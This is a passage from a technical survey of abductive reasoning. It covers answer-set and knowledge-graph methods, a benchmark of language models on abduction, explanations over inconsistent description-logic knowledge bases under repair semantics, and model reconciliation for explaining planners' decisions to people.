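$$\leftarrow \text{rich mixture}, \text{lean mixture}$$

$$\leftarrow \text{not high fuel consumption} \qquad\quad \leftarrow \text{not overheating}$$

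The first constraint leaves 12 candidates, and the other two reduce these to the three explanations in our original table. Answer-set solvers also accept an instruction to minimise a total, which here would keep only the two pairs.

The encoding is short and easy to change, but it depends on the rules being Horn. With Horn rules, each choice of faults produces a single answer set, which contains exactly the symptoms that follow. Suppose we add a rule that a clogged radiator leads to overheating or to a coolant leak. Choosing "clogged radiator" then gives two answer sets, one with each effect, and the constraints keep the one with overheating. The program would return the clogged radiator as an explanation of the overheating, though it is only a credulous one. To get skeptical explanations, we need a second search for an answer set without the query, such as the constraint test that Sakama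 and Inoue devised. This search corresponds to the extra level in the table.

### Choosing a method by machine learning

No single abduction method is best on every problem, so Koitz-Hristov and Wotawa trained a program to choose one for each. They started with seven methods, including consequence finding and proof-tree completion, and records of how long each took on Horn models.

The selector treats a model as a graph and ignores what the model means. The graph has an arrow from each atom in a rule's condition to the rule's conclusion. The selector computes features of the graph, such as the number of hypotheses, the number of symptoms and how they are connected. A classifier learns from the records to predict the fastest method from these features. For a new problem, the program computes the features, uses the classifier to choose a method and runs it. This saves time overall only if computing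 the features takes less time than a good choice saves.

In the experiments, the selector was competitive with always using one fixed method. This is a modest result, because someone who already knows which method is usually fastest on their models can use that one. The selector should help more when the models vary a lot. On a given problem, a selector could beat the best method in its collection only by running two at once, which this one doesn't do.

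### What language models do

The methods so far need formulas, but language models can propose explanations for evidence written in ordinary prose. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 27 datasets from ten fields, including medicine, cybersecurity and formal reasoning, with 50 cases from each.

The models were much better at recognising a good explanation than at producing one. On ART, a collection of short everyday stories, they averaged 84.5% when choosing an explanation and 38.2% when writing one. On e-CARE, which is about everyday causes, the averages were 82.8% and 47.5%. In logical abduction, too, testing a hypothesis is easier than finding one, though the gap may have quite different causes in people and language models.

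The table shows results for the four larger models on four harder datasets. Where there are two figures, the first is for a direct answer and the second is for an answer after written reasoning.

| Dataset | GPT-5.6-Luna | Gemini-3.8-Flash | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (rules in English) | 37.3 / 40.0 | 40.0 / 44.0 | 42.0 / 47.3 | 34.0 / 59.3 |
| UniADILR (formal reasoning) | 42.7 / 33.3 | 72.0 / 76.0 | 64.0 / 46.7 | 14.0 / 14.3 |
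| Cloud-OpsBench (faults in cloud systems) | 6.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| AthenaBench (who is behind a cyberattack) | 30.0 | 44.0 | 26.0 | 20.0 |

Written reasoning helped on ProofWriter, where the model has to chain rules together, but it lowered two of the four scores on UniADILR. Qwen's 59.3 is uncertain, because its three runs differed widely and the Qwen models left many reasoning runs incomplete. On Cloud-OpsBench, the benchmark closest to the root-cause analysis in the last section, a model had to name both the type of fault and the faulty component, and the four smaller models never succeeded.

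AthenaBench tests whether models revise their answers as evidence arrives over four to six turns. The model names a culprit after each turn, and in 78.5% of the 400 runs it named the same one every time. Only seven runs went from a wrong first answer to a right final one, and two went from a right one to a wrong one. An ATMS, by contrast, keeps every minimal explanation until new information contradicts it.

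Language models could score higher than this, because the eight tested did not include the strongest ones of late 2026, and Salimi and colleagues switched off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning in the multi-turn tasks. Another language model graded most of the free-form answers, and nobody systematically measured how reliable its grading was.

The grading also differs from our definition of an explanation, because it compares an answer with a reference explanation instead of checking that the hypothesis is consistent and entails the query. If the reference for the car engine were "rich mixture and low oil", a grader could mark "rich mixture and low water" as wrong, though both are correct. For tasks with explicit rules, a solver could check the two conditions directly and accept any valid explanation.

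A solver could also check a model's hypotheses before anyone relies on them. For Horn rules this check takes polynomial time, so the model would do the harder part, which is the search. Salimi and colleagues found that the written reasoning behind wrong answers tended to contain more unresolved contradictions from the first steps, which suggests that a consistency check might catch some errors early. However, the prose must first be translated into formulas for the solver, and a mistake in the translation would go unnoticed.

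### Overlap in place of entailment

Some programs generate hypotheses over knowledge graphs, large collections of facts such as "Alice publishes in machine learning". Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Abductive Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs through Complex Logical Hypothesis Generation*, train a model for this task. The observation is a set of individuals, and the hypothesis is a logical description that should fit them. They reward the model for overlap between the observed set $O$ and the set $A$ of individuals that fit the description in the graph:

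$$J(O, A) = \frac{|O \cap A|}{|O \cup A|}$$

Suppose a company hired Alice, Carl and Dora, and we want a description that accounts for this. Here are three candidates:

| Description | Who fits it | Overlap | Covers everyone hired? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes in AI | Alice, Carl, Dora and Erik | 3/4 | yes |
| Has a doctorate in AI | Alice and Carl | 2/3 | no |
| Is a person | 1,000 people, including all three | 3/1,000 | yes |

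If we read a description as the rule "the company hires everyone who fits it", the first and third descriptions entail that all three people were hired. The second doesn't explain Dora's hiring, but its overlap is far higher than the third's. Unlike entailment, overlap penalises "is a person" for fitting almost everybody.

Adding a logical check to overlap would therefore be useful. It would show that the doctorate doesn't account for Dora, and it could reject "publishes in AI" if the knowledge base recorded that the company had turned Erik down. But no hypothesis can contradict a graph that contains only positive facts, so the consistency condition would exclude nothing until somebody added such records or rules.

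## What happens when the knowledge base contradicts itself?

If a knowledge base has rules that forbid something, its data can violate them. The standard definition of an explanation then no longer works, because adding a hypothesis cannot restore consistency and every query already follows from the contradiction.

Bienvenu, Bourgaux and Goasdoué (2019), in *Computing and Explaining Query Answers over Inconsistent DL-Lite Knowledge Bases*, assume that the errors lie in the facts. Experts write the ontology and debug it at length, whereas the facts are far more numerous and change often. Correcting the facts may take too long, or nobody may know which of two conflicting entries is wrong. They therefore keep the ontology and ask what still follows if some of the facts are false.

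### Repairs and conflicts

A repair is a largest subset of the facts that is consistent with the ontology, meaning that putting back any other stored fact would cause a contradiction. A conflict is a smallest subset of the facts that contradicts the ontology.

Bienvenu and colleagues use an example about a university employee called Ann. According to the data, she is a postdoc, an associate professor and a full professor, she advises Bob, and she teaches three courses. The ontology contains these rules:

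- Associate professors, full professors and people who advise somebody are professors.
- Professors and postdocs have PhDs.
- Nobody is both an associate and a full professor, and no professor is a postdoc.

There are four conflicts, each a pair of facts. "Postdoc" conflicts with "associate professor", "full professor" and "advises Bob", and the two ranks of professor conflict with each other. This gives three repairs. One keeps "postdoc", and each of the others keeps "advises Bob" and one of the two ranks. All three keep the courses.

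Each repair forms a consistent knowledge base with the ontology, so we can treat its conclusions as a belief set. Credulous entailment, called brave entailment in this setting, requires the query to follow from at least one repair. Skeptical entailment, called AR entailment (for "ABox repair"), requires it to follow from every repair. A stricter reading, IAR, uses only the facts common to all repairs.

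| Query | Brave | AR | IAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is a professor. | yes | no | no |
| Ann has a PhD and teaches. | yes | yes | no |
| Ann teaches. | yes | yes | yes |

Ann has a PhD in every repair, but for different reasons, and no fact that implies this is in all three repairs. Whatever follows under IAR also follows under AR, and whatever follows under AR also follows under the brave reading. According to *Using ASP(Q) to Handle Inconsistent Prioritized Data* (2026), this also holds when some facts take priority over others. Bienvenu and colleagues suggest using all three readings together to sort answers into almost sure, likely and possible.

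### Two glucose readings and a coma

A hypothesis explains a query under brave or AR semantics if the query follows in that sense once we add the hypothesis to the facts. In *ABox Abduction for Inconsistent Knowledge Bases under Repair Semantics*, Haak, Koopmann, Mahmood and Turhan illustrate this with a diabetic patient who has passed out. Their ontology contains these rules:

- No glucose level is both high and low.
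- A patient with a high or a low glucose level is in a glycemic crisis.
- A high glucose level together with an insulin overdose leads to a diabetic coma.
- A glycemic crisis together with ketoacidosis (a build-up of acids in the blood) leads to a diabetic coma.

A glucose monitor shows a high level. The data are still consistent, and both "insulin overdose" and "ketoacidosis" explain the coma by the standard definition. The doctor then checks with a finger-stick sensor, which shows a low level. The two readings conflict, so there are two repairs, each keeping one reading.

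| Hypothesis | With the high reading | With the low reading | Explains the coma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | crisis | crisis | no |
| Insulin overdose | crisis and coma | crisis | only under brave semantics |
| Ketoacidosis | crisis and coma | crisis and coma | under brave and AR semantics |

(In reality, an insulin overdose lowers blood glucose. If the third rule were about low levels instead, the last column would stay the same.)

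Haak and colleagues conclude that a cautious doctor should investigate ketoacidosis first. This is reasonable if the doctor has no other information, but AR semantics guarantees only that ketoacidosis would explain the coma whichever reading is right, not that it is more probable. If a third measurement confirmed the high level, both hypotheses would explain the coma again, and the overdose might be more likely.

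Under IAR, neither hypothesis is enough. The two repairs share only the fact that the patient has a glucose level, and no crisis follows from that. We would have to add "glycemic crisis" along with "ketoacidosis", although the crisis already follows from either reading. In *Towards Tractable and Practical ABox Abduction over Inconsistent Description Logic Ontologies*, Du, Wang and Shen (2015) adopted IAR because it is easier to compute. For a broad class of ontologies, they can find all minimal explanations in time polynomial in the amount of data. They warn that there may still be too many explanations for the method to be practical.

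### New conflicts

The new definition has no consistency condition. Under brave semantics in particular, it allows hypotheses that contradict much of what we know about the patient, as long as the query follows in some repair. Haak and colleagues therefore consider requiring instead that a hypothesis add no new conflicts to those already in the data. Both hypotheses about the coma meet this requirement. A weaker version is to prefer the hypotheses that add the fewest new conflicts.

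Sometimes a new conflict is useful, because the hypothesis is right and a stored fact is wrong. Suppose the patient's file contains the entry "does not take insulin", and the ontology rules out an insulin overdose for such patients. The hypothesis "insulin overdose" then creates a new conflict. The entry may be years old, so the conflict would give the doctor a reason to check it.

In ordinary abduction, if a query has any explanation, then the query itself is one, provided we allow it as a hypothesis. This still holds under AR semantics, but it is much easier for a query to have no explanation. For example, one repair contains "postdoc", which rules out "Ann is a professor". Whatever we add to the data, this repair extends to a repair of the enlarged data that still contains "postdoc". So nothing we add, not even "Ann is a professor" itself, makes that query follow from every repair. Haak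 and colleagues prove that a query has an AR explanation exactly when it is consistent with every repair.

They treat "consistent with every repair" as equivalent to "adds no new conflict", but the two conditions differ for facts already in the data. Adding "Ann is a postdoc" a second time creates no new conflict, yet two of the three repairs still exclude it. Requiring consistency with every repair gives the right result, that "Ann is a postdoc" has no AR explanation.

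Under brave semantics, the query explains itself unless the ontology rules it out, but it may cause an avoidable conflict. Haak and colleagues show this with a knowledge base written in letters, which we can read as statements about a researcher called Leo. In the data, Leo is a postdoc and has a permanent contract. Under the rules, no postdoc has a permanent contract, no professor is a postdoc, and anyone with a permanent contract who heads a lab is a professor.

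Adding "Leo is a professor" creates a new conflict with "postdoc". Adding "Leo heads a lab" still explains, under brave semantics, why Leo is a professor, but it creates no new conflict because he is a professor only in the repair that keeps his contract, and that repair has already dropped "postdoc".

### An explanation that disappears and comes back

Under AR semantics, an addition can destroy an explanation and a second addition can restore it. Haak and colleagues gave an example in their 2025 paper *Why not?*, again in letters. In a medical reading, the rules are as follows:

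- A glucose level is not both high and low, and a ketone test is not both positive and negative.
- A high level with a positive test leads to a coma, and so does a low level with a positive test.
- A severe head injury leads to a coma.

We start without any facts and add them in three stages:

| Facts | Repairs | Repairs in which the coma follows |
|---|---|---|
| High level, low level, positive test | 2 | 2 |
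| The same and a negative test | 4 | 2 |
| The same and a head injury | 4 | 4 |

The first set explains the coma because the test is positive in both repairs. The second set doesn't, because the negative test adds two repairs that contain no positive test. The third set explains the coma because the head injury conflicts with nothing and is therefore in every repair.

As with default theories, leaving out one member at a time is not enough to check that an explanation is subset-minimal. For example, a shop's records list today as both Monday and Tuesday. The shop can open if Ann works. On Mondays it can also open if Bo and Cy both work, but Ann never works with either of them on Mondays. The query is that the shop can open.

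| Hypothesis: who works today | Can the shop open in every repair? |
|---|---|
| Ann, Bo and Cy | yes |
| Ann and Bo | no, not in the repair with Monday and Bo |
| Ann and Cy | no, not in the repair with Monday and Cy |
| Bo and Cy | no, not in the repair with Tuesday |
| Ann | yes |

A program that started with all three people and tried leaving out one at a time would return all three, even though Ann alone is enough.

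### How hard is it?

Haak and colleagues worked out the complexity for two description logics people use for large knowledge bases, DL-Lite and $\mathcal{EL}_\bot$. In DL-Lite, a conflict involves at most two facts, and one fact is always enough to derive that an individual belongs to a class. $\mathcal{EL}_\bot$ extends the simple logic $\mathcal{EL}$ with rules that forbid combinations, and its conflicts and derivations may both need many facts.

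The one new class in the table, NL, contains the problems that a program can solve with very little memory if it may guess. All of these problems are also in P. Every entry except the open one is a completeness result.

| Question | DL-Lite, brave | DL-Lite, AR | $\mathcal{EL}_\bot$, brave | $\mathcal{EL}_\bot$, AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an explanation? | NL | NL | P | coNP |
| Is there one within a given signature? | NL | coNP | NP | $\Sigma_2$ |
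| Is there one that adds no new conflict? | NL | NL | $\Sigma_2$ | coNP |
| Is this hypothesis an explanation? | NL | coNP | NP | coNP |
| Is it a subset-minimal explanation? | NL | DP | DP | $\Pi_2$ |
| Is it an explanation with the fewest conflicts? | NL | NL | open | coNP |

For DL-Lite under AR semantics, deciding whether an explanation exists is easier than checking a given one. To decide whether one exists, a program only has to compare the query with each stored fact in turn. To check a given hypothesis, it may have to consider every repair, and thirty patients with two conflicting readings each produce $2^{30}$ repairs, more than a billion.

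A signature that excludes the query makes AR abduction harder, because the program can no longer simply test the query itself as a hypothesis. In $\mathcal{EL}_\bot$ it then has to search for a hypothesis and, for each candidate, search for a repair in which the query fails. Forbidding new conflicts has the opposite effect, leaving the complexity unchanged under AR semantics but raising it from P to $\Sigma_2$ under brave semantics, because another hypothesis may succeed where the query does not, as in Leo's case.

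Subset-minimality is hardest to check in $\mathcal{EL}_\bot$ under AR semantics, for the reason the shop example illustrates. It is easier in DL-Lite, where a set of proposed facts contains an AR explanation exactly when, for every repair of the original data, some single fact, proposed or stored, yields the query and is consistent with that repair. To check minimality, a program can remove each member of the set in turn and apply this test to the rest, which also covers all the smaller subsets.

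The open entry concerns counting. In $\mathcal{EL}_\bot$, one hypothesis can create exponentially many conflicts, so even comparing two hypotheses may take a lot of computation.

These are worst cases, and checking AR entailment is often feasible in practice. Bienvenu and colleagues built CQAPri, a program for DL-Lite that works with the causes of a query, meaning the minimal consistent sets of facts that entail it.

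1. If the query has no cause, it doesn't follow even bravely.
2. If some cause is free of conflicts, the query follows under IAR and therefore under AR.
3. Otherwise, a satisfiability solver looks for a consistent set of facts that contradicts every cause. If it finds one, some repair lacks the query. If there is none, the query follows under AR.

"Ann has a PhD" has four causes, each a single fact: "postdoc", "associate professor", "full professor" and "advises Bob". Only "postdoc" contradicts "advises Bob", so the solver must choose it. The solver must also contradict "postdoc", but any fact that does so is inconsistent with having chosen it. Ann therefore has a PhD in every repair.

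In tests on a university benchmark, the second step settled a large share of the AR answers, which Bienvenu and colleagues give as a main reason the method was fast enough. Data with many more conflicts would probably leave more work for the solver. The same procedure could check a proposed explanation by adding the hypothesis to the facts and testing the query again.

### Explaining a missing answer by what blocks it

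For "Ann is a professor", the solver does find a suitable set, because "Postdoc" contradicts all three causes. Bienvenu and colleagues use such sets to explain why a query follows bravely but not under AR. Each explanation is a minimal consistent set of facts that contradicts every cause. These facts are already in the knowledge base, whereas abduction is a search for facts to add.

Lukasiewicz, Malizia and Molinaro (2025), in *Explanations for Negative Query Answers under Inconsistency-Tolerant Semantics*, describe the same situation through the facts that a repair loses. In their example, the data list one person, whom we can call Pat, as a professor, a reader, a department chair, a dean and a pro vice-chancellor. The rules are:

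- A professor who is a chair can be elected for three years, and so can a reader who is a pro vice-chancellor.
- Nobody is both a professor and a reader.
- A dean is neither a chair nor a reader.

Pat can be elected for three years in two of the three repairs, but not in the one that contains "professor", "dean" and "pro vice-chancellor". Lukasiewicz and colleagues explain the failure in that repair by the loss of "reader" and "chair", since each cause of the query contains one of them. The explanation under Bienvenu and colleagues' definition is "dean", which contradicts both causes. If we delete "dean", two repairs remain, and Pat can be elected for three years in both.

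The two accounts suit different users. According to the 2022 paper of the same title, a user who expected the answer will want to know which facts block it, because removing them may restore the answer. A user who expected the answer to be missing may prefer to see which facts the repair dropped.

Abduction helps little in Pat's case. Every other fact that the rules need is already in the data, so the only addition that would make the query follow is the query itself. "Ann is a professor" has no AR explanation, but deleting "postdoc" is enough to make it follow.

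The coma query, by contrast, has no cause in the original data, which contain neither an overdose nor ketoacidosis, so there is no cause for another fact to block. In this case the account by Lukasiewicz and colleagues returns an empty set, and Bienvenu and colleagues refer such cases to abduction. Haak and colleagues likewise present their work as a complement to the other two accounts, for queries that cannot be recovered by deleting facts.

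Some queries need both kinds of explanation. Suppose the doctor adds a blood test result showing that the diabetic patient did take too much insulin. The coma now follows under brave semantics but not under AR, because the low reading blocks it. If the doctor deleted that reading, the coma would follow from the remaining data. Whether to delete it depends on whether the finger-stick sensor was wrong, which neither kind of explanation can establish.

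*Query-driven Repairing of Inconsistent DL-Lite Knowledge Bases* (2016), also by Bienvenu, Bourgaux and Goasdoué, leaves part of this judgement to users. They mark which answers are wrong and which are missing, and the method looks for a plan of deletions and additions that corrects as many of these errors as possible. Extended abduction can also add and remove facts, but it starts from a single observation instead of a list of wrong and missing answers.

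## How can an AI planner's decision be explained to someone who believes different things?

Methods for handling contradictory data usually assume that any errors are in the facts, not the rules. But when a planning program, which searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, has to explain its plan to a person, the disagreement is often about the rules. The program and the person may agree that a generator's tank is full but disagree about what the switch does. A plan that works under the program's rules can then look impossible or wasteful to the person. A justification from the program's own knowledge base may not help, because it doesn't show which of the person's beliefs makes the plan look wrong.

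Tathagata Chakraborti and colleagues proposed model reconciliation for this problem in 2017. A "model" here is a full description of the planning problem, not a truth assignment. The planner keeps its own model and an estimate of the person's, and looks for the fewest changes to the person's model that make the plan optimal in that model too.

### Two knowledge bases

Vasileiou and colleagues restated the problem in logic. The planner has a knowledge base $K_a$, the human has $K_h$, and the query $q$ follows from $K_a$ but not from $K_h$. "Follows" can mean skeptically or credulously. A set of formulas $S$ is an explanation of $q$ if

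1. $S$ is part of $K_a$ and entails $q$ by itself, and
2. $(K_h \cup S) \setminus R$ is consistent and entails $q$, where $R$ contains the formulas that the person has to give up.

They prefer a small $R$ but do not require it. The explanation also does not have to settle every disagreement. If block A is on top of block B in the planner's knowledge base, but the person believes B is on top of A, this difference may remain after the explanation.

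An earlier version, *A Preliminary Logic-based Approach for Explanation Generation* by Vasileiou, Yeoh and Son, uses only skeptical entailment and assumes that $K_h$ is part of $K_a$. The person may then lack some of the planner's knowledge but has no false beliefs, so $R$ is empty. Under these assumptions, the second condition is the ordinary definition of an abductive explanation, with the planner's knowledge base as the hypothesis set.

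### A plan as a set of formulas

To apply the definition, we must write the planning problem in logic. The usual encoding, which Henry Kautz and Bart Selman introduced in 1992, has a separate atom for each fact and each action at each time step. *A Logic-Based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a generator that has two actions. "Switch on" requires a full tank, uses up the fuel and starts the generator. "Switch off" requires a running generator and makes it true that the generator has run. The goal is for the generator to have run, and the plan is to switch it on at time 0 and off at time 1.

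| Kind of formula | Example |
|---|---|
| Starting state | $\text{fuel}_0,\ \neg\text{running}_0,\ \neg\text{ran}_0$ |
| Goal | $\text{ran}_2$ |
| What an action requires and does | $\text{on}_0 \rightarrow \text{fuel}_0$ and $\text{on}_0 \rightarrow \text{running}_1$ |
| No change without an action | $(\neg\text{running}_0 \wedge \text{running}_1) \rightarrow \text{on}_0$ |
| One action at a time | $\neg\text{on}_0 \vee \neg\text{off}_0$ |

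The fourth kind of formula, called a frame axiom, prevents anything from changing without a cause. Like the reversed rules in fault diagnosis, frame axioms run from effect to cause and assume that the list of causes is complete.

Under these formulas, nobody can switch the generator off at time 0, because it isn't running, so it has not yet run at time 1. But it has run at time 2, so somebody switches it off at time 1. It must be running by then, so somebody switches it on at time 0. Every model of the knowledge base therefore contains the plan, and a satisfiability solver that looks for a model will find the plan.

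A plan $\pi$ with $n$ steps is valid if some model contains both the plan and the goal $g_n$, which is a credulous claim:

$$K \models^c \pi \wedge g_n$$

As with the robot's two corridors, one model is enough because other models may contain other good plans.

To be optimal, a valid plan must also have no shorter rival. A single model in which the goal comes true earlier would be such a rival, so this part of the claim is skeptical:

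$$K \models^s \neg g_0 \wedge \neg g_1 \wedge \ldots \wedge \neg g_{n-1}$$

For the generator, the skeptical query is $\neg\text{ran}_0 \wedge \neg\text{ran}_1$. The starting state gives the first half, and we derived the second half above.

Now suppose that a person knows nothing about switching off, so $K_h$ lacks every formula that mentions it. In the 2022 paper, Vasileiou and colleagues describe the plan as both invalid and suboptimal for this person, and explain it with all eight missing formulas. By their own definition, however, the plan is already valid. Nothing in $K_h$ restricts "switch off", so some model contains both actions and the goal. Only optimality fails, because in other models the generator has run by time 1 for no reason at all. Two of the eight formulas are enough to exclude those models:

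$$(\neg\text{ran}_0 \wedge \text{ran}_1) \rightarrow \text{off}_0 \qquad\quad \text{off}_0 \rightarrow \text{running}_0$$

In words, the generator counts as having run only after somebody switches it off, and nobody can switch off a generator that isn't running.

Under the credulous test, the fewer rules someone knows, the more models their knowledge base has, and the more plans count as valid for them. A skeptical test would match the intended meaning better. We take the goal out of the knowledge base, add the plan's actions, and check that the result is consistent and entails the goal. The planner's knowledge base passes this test, but the person's fails because they don't know what switching off achieves.

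### "Abductive explanation cannot be applied"

Vasileiou and colleagues use two examples to argue that abduction cannot do what their definition does, and the 2022 paper repeats both with the generator. In the first, the only action is "switch on" and the goal is a running generator, but the person doesn't know that switching it on starts it.

| | Formulas |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge bases | $\text{fuel}_0,\ \neg\text{running}_0,\ \text{running}_1,\ \text{on}_0 \rightarrow \text{fuel}_0$ |
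| Only the planner's | $\text{on}_0 \rightarrow \text{running}_1$ and $(\neg\text{running}_0 \wedge \text{running}_1) \rightarrow \text{on}_0$ |

The paper's explanation consists of the two formulas in the last row. According to the paper, abduction doesn't apply because $K_h$ contains no causal rules that could lead to the query.

This is true only if every hypothesis must be an atom. A hypothesis set can also contain rules, as in the search for the missing link between professors and researchers, and the definition of abduction that Vasileiou and colleagues cite doesn't exclude them. Let the query be $\text{on}_0$, the plan itself. Under credulous entailment, it already follows from $K_h$, so there is nothing to explain. Under skeptical entailment, it doesn't follow, but adding the second rule, which is consistent with $K_h$, makes it follow. Abduction therefore succeeds with one rule,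 whereas the explanation Vasileiou and colleagues give has two.

This result is an odd explanation, though, because it amounts to "the generator will be running, so somebody must have switched it on", when the person needs to hear that the switch starts the generator. The query causes the problem, not abduction, because $K_h$ contains the goal as if it were already certain. If we use the skeptical test for validity instead, the missing formula is $\text{on}_0 \rightarrow \text{running}_1$. With only one step, this formula does little more than restate the query, but it is what the person didn't know. The 2022 paper also accepts trivial explanations when a fact is missing.

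In the second example, the generator has a reserve switch that works only with a half-full tank. The person thinks that this is the only way to start it:

$$(\neg\text{running}_0 \wedge \text{running}_1) \rightarrow \text{reserve}_0$$

The tank is full and therefore not half full, so the reserve switch won't work. Since the goal requires a running generator, the person's knowledge base $K_h$ is inconsistent, and Vasileiou and colleagues conclude that abduction fails here for that reason. They replace the person's rule with the planner's, whose conclusion is "$\text{on}_0 \vee \text{reserve}_0$", and add the rule that the main switch starts the generator.

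The basic definition fails because adding formulas cannot restore consistency. But extended abduction, which Sakama and Inoue developed for logic programs, can also remove them. If we replace the person's rule with the planner's version, somebody must have used one of the two switches. Using the reserve switch is impossible, so it was the main one. The changed knowledge base is consistent and entails the plan. In their closing discussion, Vasileiou and colleagues describe an explanation in the same form that extended abduction uses: a pair of sets, one to add and one to remove, such that the changed knowledge base skeptically entails the query.

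The person is unaware of the same thing in both examples, but the first knowledge base has no frame axiom for the generator, while the second has a wrong one. Since the standard encoding always includes frame axioms, someone who is unaware of a cause will normally have a false frame axiom, as in the second example. Explaining a plan to them therefore normally means removing that axiom, so plain abduction, which only adds formulas, would often be too weak.

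Vasileiou and colleagues also compare their method with theories of belief change. In the first example, standard belief revision gives the same result as their method because the new formulas contradict nothing. A related operation, belief update, gives a worse result because it leaves open three possibilities, including one in which the generator was running from the start. Belief update suits cases where the world has changed, but in this example the world has stayed the same and the person had misunderstood it.

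### What the second knowledge base adds

Model reconciliation is distinctive because an explanation can add only formulas that are already in the planner's knowledge base, whereas a mechanic's hypothesis about an engine is a guess that may be false. The only question is which formulas to pass on. An explanation always exists, since in the worst case the person can adopt the planner's whole knowledge base.

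Explanations also don't need to be ranked by probability. In the 2022 paper, an explanation ranks higher if it has, for example, fewer formulas, fewer formulas that are new to the person, or fewer literals.

The drawback is that this method treats the planner's knowledge base as correct and complete. Suppose a technician correctly believes that the main switch is broken. If her belief conflicts with the planner's formulas, the method treats it as an error for her to give up. The definition includes no way to correct the planner's knowledge base instead.

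Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2020), in *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, brought the definition closer to abduction. In their version, the formulas that support the query may come from both knowledge bases, and only those new to the person count towards the length of the explanation. This also fixes a flaw in the generator example. The first condition of the original definition requires the explanation to entail $\text{on}_0$ by itself, but the two rules offered entail it only when combined with the shared facts that the generator was off and is now running.

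### Explanation sizes and running times

The same paper adapts the hitting-set method for finding a smallest explanation to two knowledge bases. The program first removes from $K_h$ a minimal set of formulas that conflict with $K_a$. It then looks for the smallest set of the planner's formulas to add. Deciding whether there is an explanation with at most $k$ formulas is $\Sigma_2$-complete, the same level of the polynomial hierarchy as abduction with arbitrary formulas.

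Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh used 12 problems from the International Planning Competition as the planner's knowledge and randomly deleted parts of them to simulate the person's knowledge. The explanations contained between one and 12 formulas. For one problem about stacking blocks, they deleted everything that the actions require from the person's version. Their program found an explanation in 0.2 seconds, while the earlier program by Chakraborti and colleagues took 129.5 seconds. They also tested formulas unrelated to planning, taken from satisfiability competitions. One of these explanations took 92 seconds to find and had 708 clauses, so it would be useless to a human reader.

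The 2022 program searches in order of cost but starts with a shortcut that uses the only model of the planner's knowledge base containing the plan. It checks the person's formulas against the relevant part of that model and replaces each one that is false in it. In the reserve switch example, this finds the wrong rule immediately. The shortcut can also correct beliefs irrelevant to the query, so the explanation may be longer than necessary.

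Vasileiou and colleagues tested it on ten kinds of planning problem. Neither their program nor the earlier one was always faster, as these results for stacking blocks show.

| Steps in the plan | Length of the explanation | Earlier program | 2022 program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.5 s | 1 s |
| 6 | 10 | 500 s | 1 s |
| 26 | 2 | 1 s | 70 s |
| 26 | 10 | no result | 85 s |

The earlier program searches through combinations of changes, so long explanations slow it down. The logical encoding grows with every step of the plan, however long the explanation is.

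In most of these tests, the person's errors made the plan look invalid but did not suggest a shorter one. The researchers therefore ran another experiment, varying the number of shorter plans that seem to work in $K_h$ but don't. With two such plans, the explanation had two formulas and took at most three seconds to find, while with ten it had ten formulas and took about 14 minutes. This fits the skeptical half of optimality, since the explanation has to eliminate every model in which the goal is reached too early.

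The 2022 program also handles hybrid planning, where quantities such as fuel change continuously and actions take time. No general planner can guarantee an optimal plan for such problems, so the explanations covered only why a plan is valid. They had at most eight formulas, and most took less than a second to find.

All these tests simulate the person's mistakes with random changes, mostly deletions. Real misconceptions may be fewer and more systematic, so the explanation lengths are weak evidence of how much a planner would have to tell an actual user.

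### Do such explanations help people?

In an experiment in the 2022 paper, human participants planned a truck's delivery between cities, only one of which had a fuel pump. The instructions gave the truck's fuel use as one gallon per mile, but the correct figure was two. At one gallon per mile, the truck could drive straight to its destination, but at two it would run out of fuel unless it detoured to the pump.

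After making a plan, one group saw text and animation explaining the error. A control group learned only which of their actions were wrong. All participants then tried to correct their plans.

| Group | Participants analysed | Corrected the plan |
|---|---|---|
| With the explanation | 35 | 32 (91%) |
| Without it | 37 | 9 (24%) |

The group with the explanation also answered an average of six out of eight comprehension questions correctly. The researchers left out 28 of the original 100 participants because these 28 had either failed to make a valid plan from the instructions or made one that needed no explanation.

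The difference is large, but the control group never learned the true fuel consumption, so the comparison was an easy test. The experiment shows that people can use the missing fact once they have it. Showing that reconciliation selects better facts than another method would require a second group with a different explanation, such as a full list of the planner's rules. The researchers had also planted the false belief themselves, so they knew exactly what to correct, and they wrote the text of the explanation by hand.

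Turning formulas into something a user can follow is a separate task. Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues, in *VizXP*, developed a visual framework for it.

### When the planner is unsure what the person believes

Outside an experiment, a planner can only estimate $K_h$. Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, give each formula in the estimate a weight. As in Markov logic, the weights determine how probable each possible world is from the person's point of view. An explanation must make the query more probable. If it contains surprising formulas, it must also name beliefs to give up, and the surprising formulas must be more probable when those beliefs are false.

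One of the paper's examples uses letters, which we can read as statements about a delivery robot. The planner's knowledge base contains the statements that it is a weekday, that the bridge is closed, and that the robot takes a detour if the bridge is closed. The person probably thinks that it is a weekday and that the bridge never closes on weekdays, each with weight 2. The query is that the robot takes the detour.

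| What the person accepts | Probability of the detour |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.50 |
| The rule about the detour | 0.55 |
| The rule, and that the bridge is closed | 1.00 |

The last row explains the detour fully, but the person would give the rule and the closed bridge together a probability of only about 0.10. If the planner adds that the bridge does sometimes close on weekdays, this rises to 0.50. For an explanation that adds $S$ and asks the person to give up $R$, the paper defines the explanatory gain as

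$$\log_2 \frac{P(q \mid S)}{P(q)} + \log_2 \frac{P(S \mid \neg R)}{P(S)}$$

Here it is about $1 + 2.4 = 3.4$. A second score, explanatory power, adds a fraction of $P(S) + P(R)$. The added term is higher when the person firmly believes $R$, which seems the wrong way round if the explanation is meant to be easy to accept.

The method also needs the weights in advance, and Vasileiou and colleagues leave open how a planner would learn them. Another extension, *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025), combines reconciliation with counterfactual explanations, which describe how things could have gone differently.

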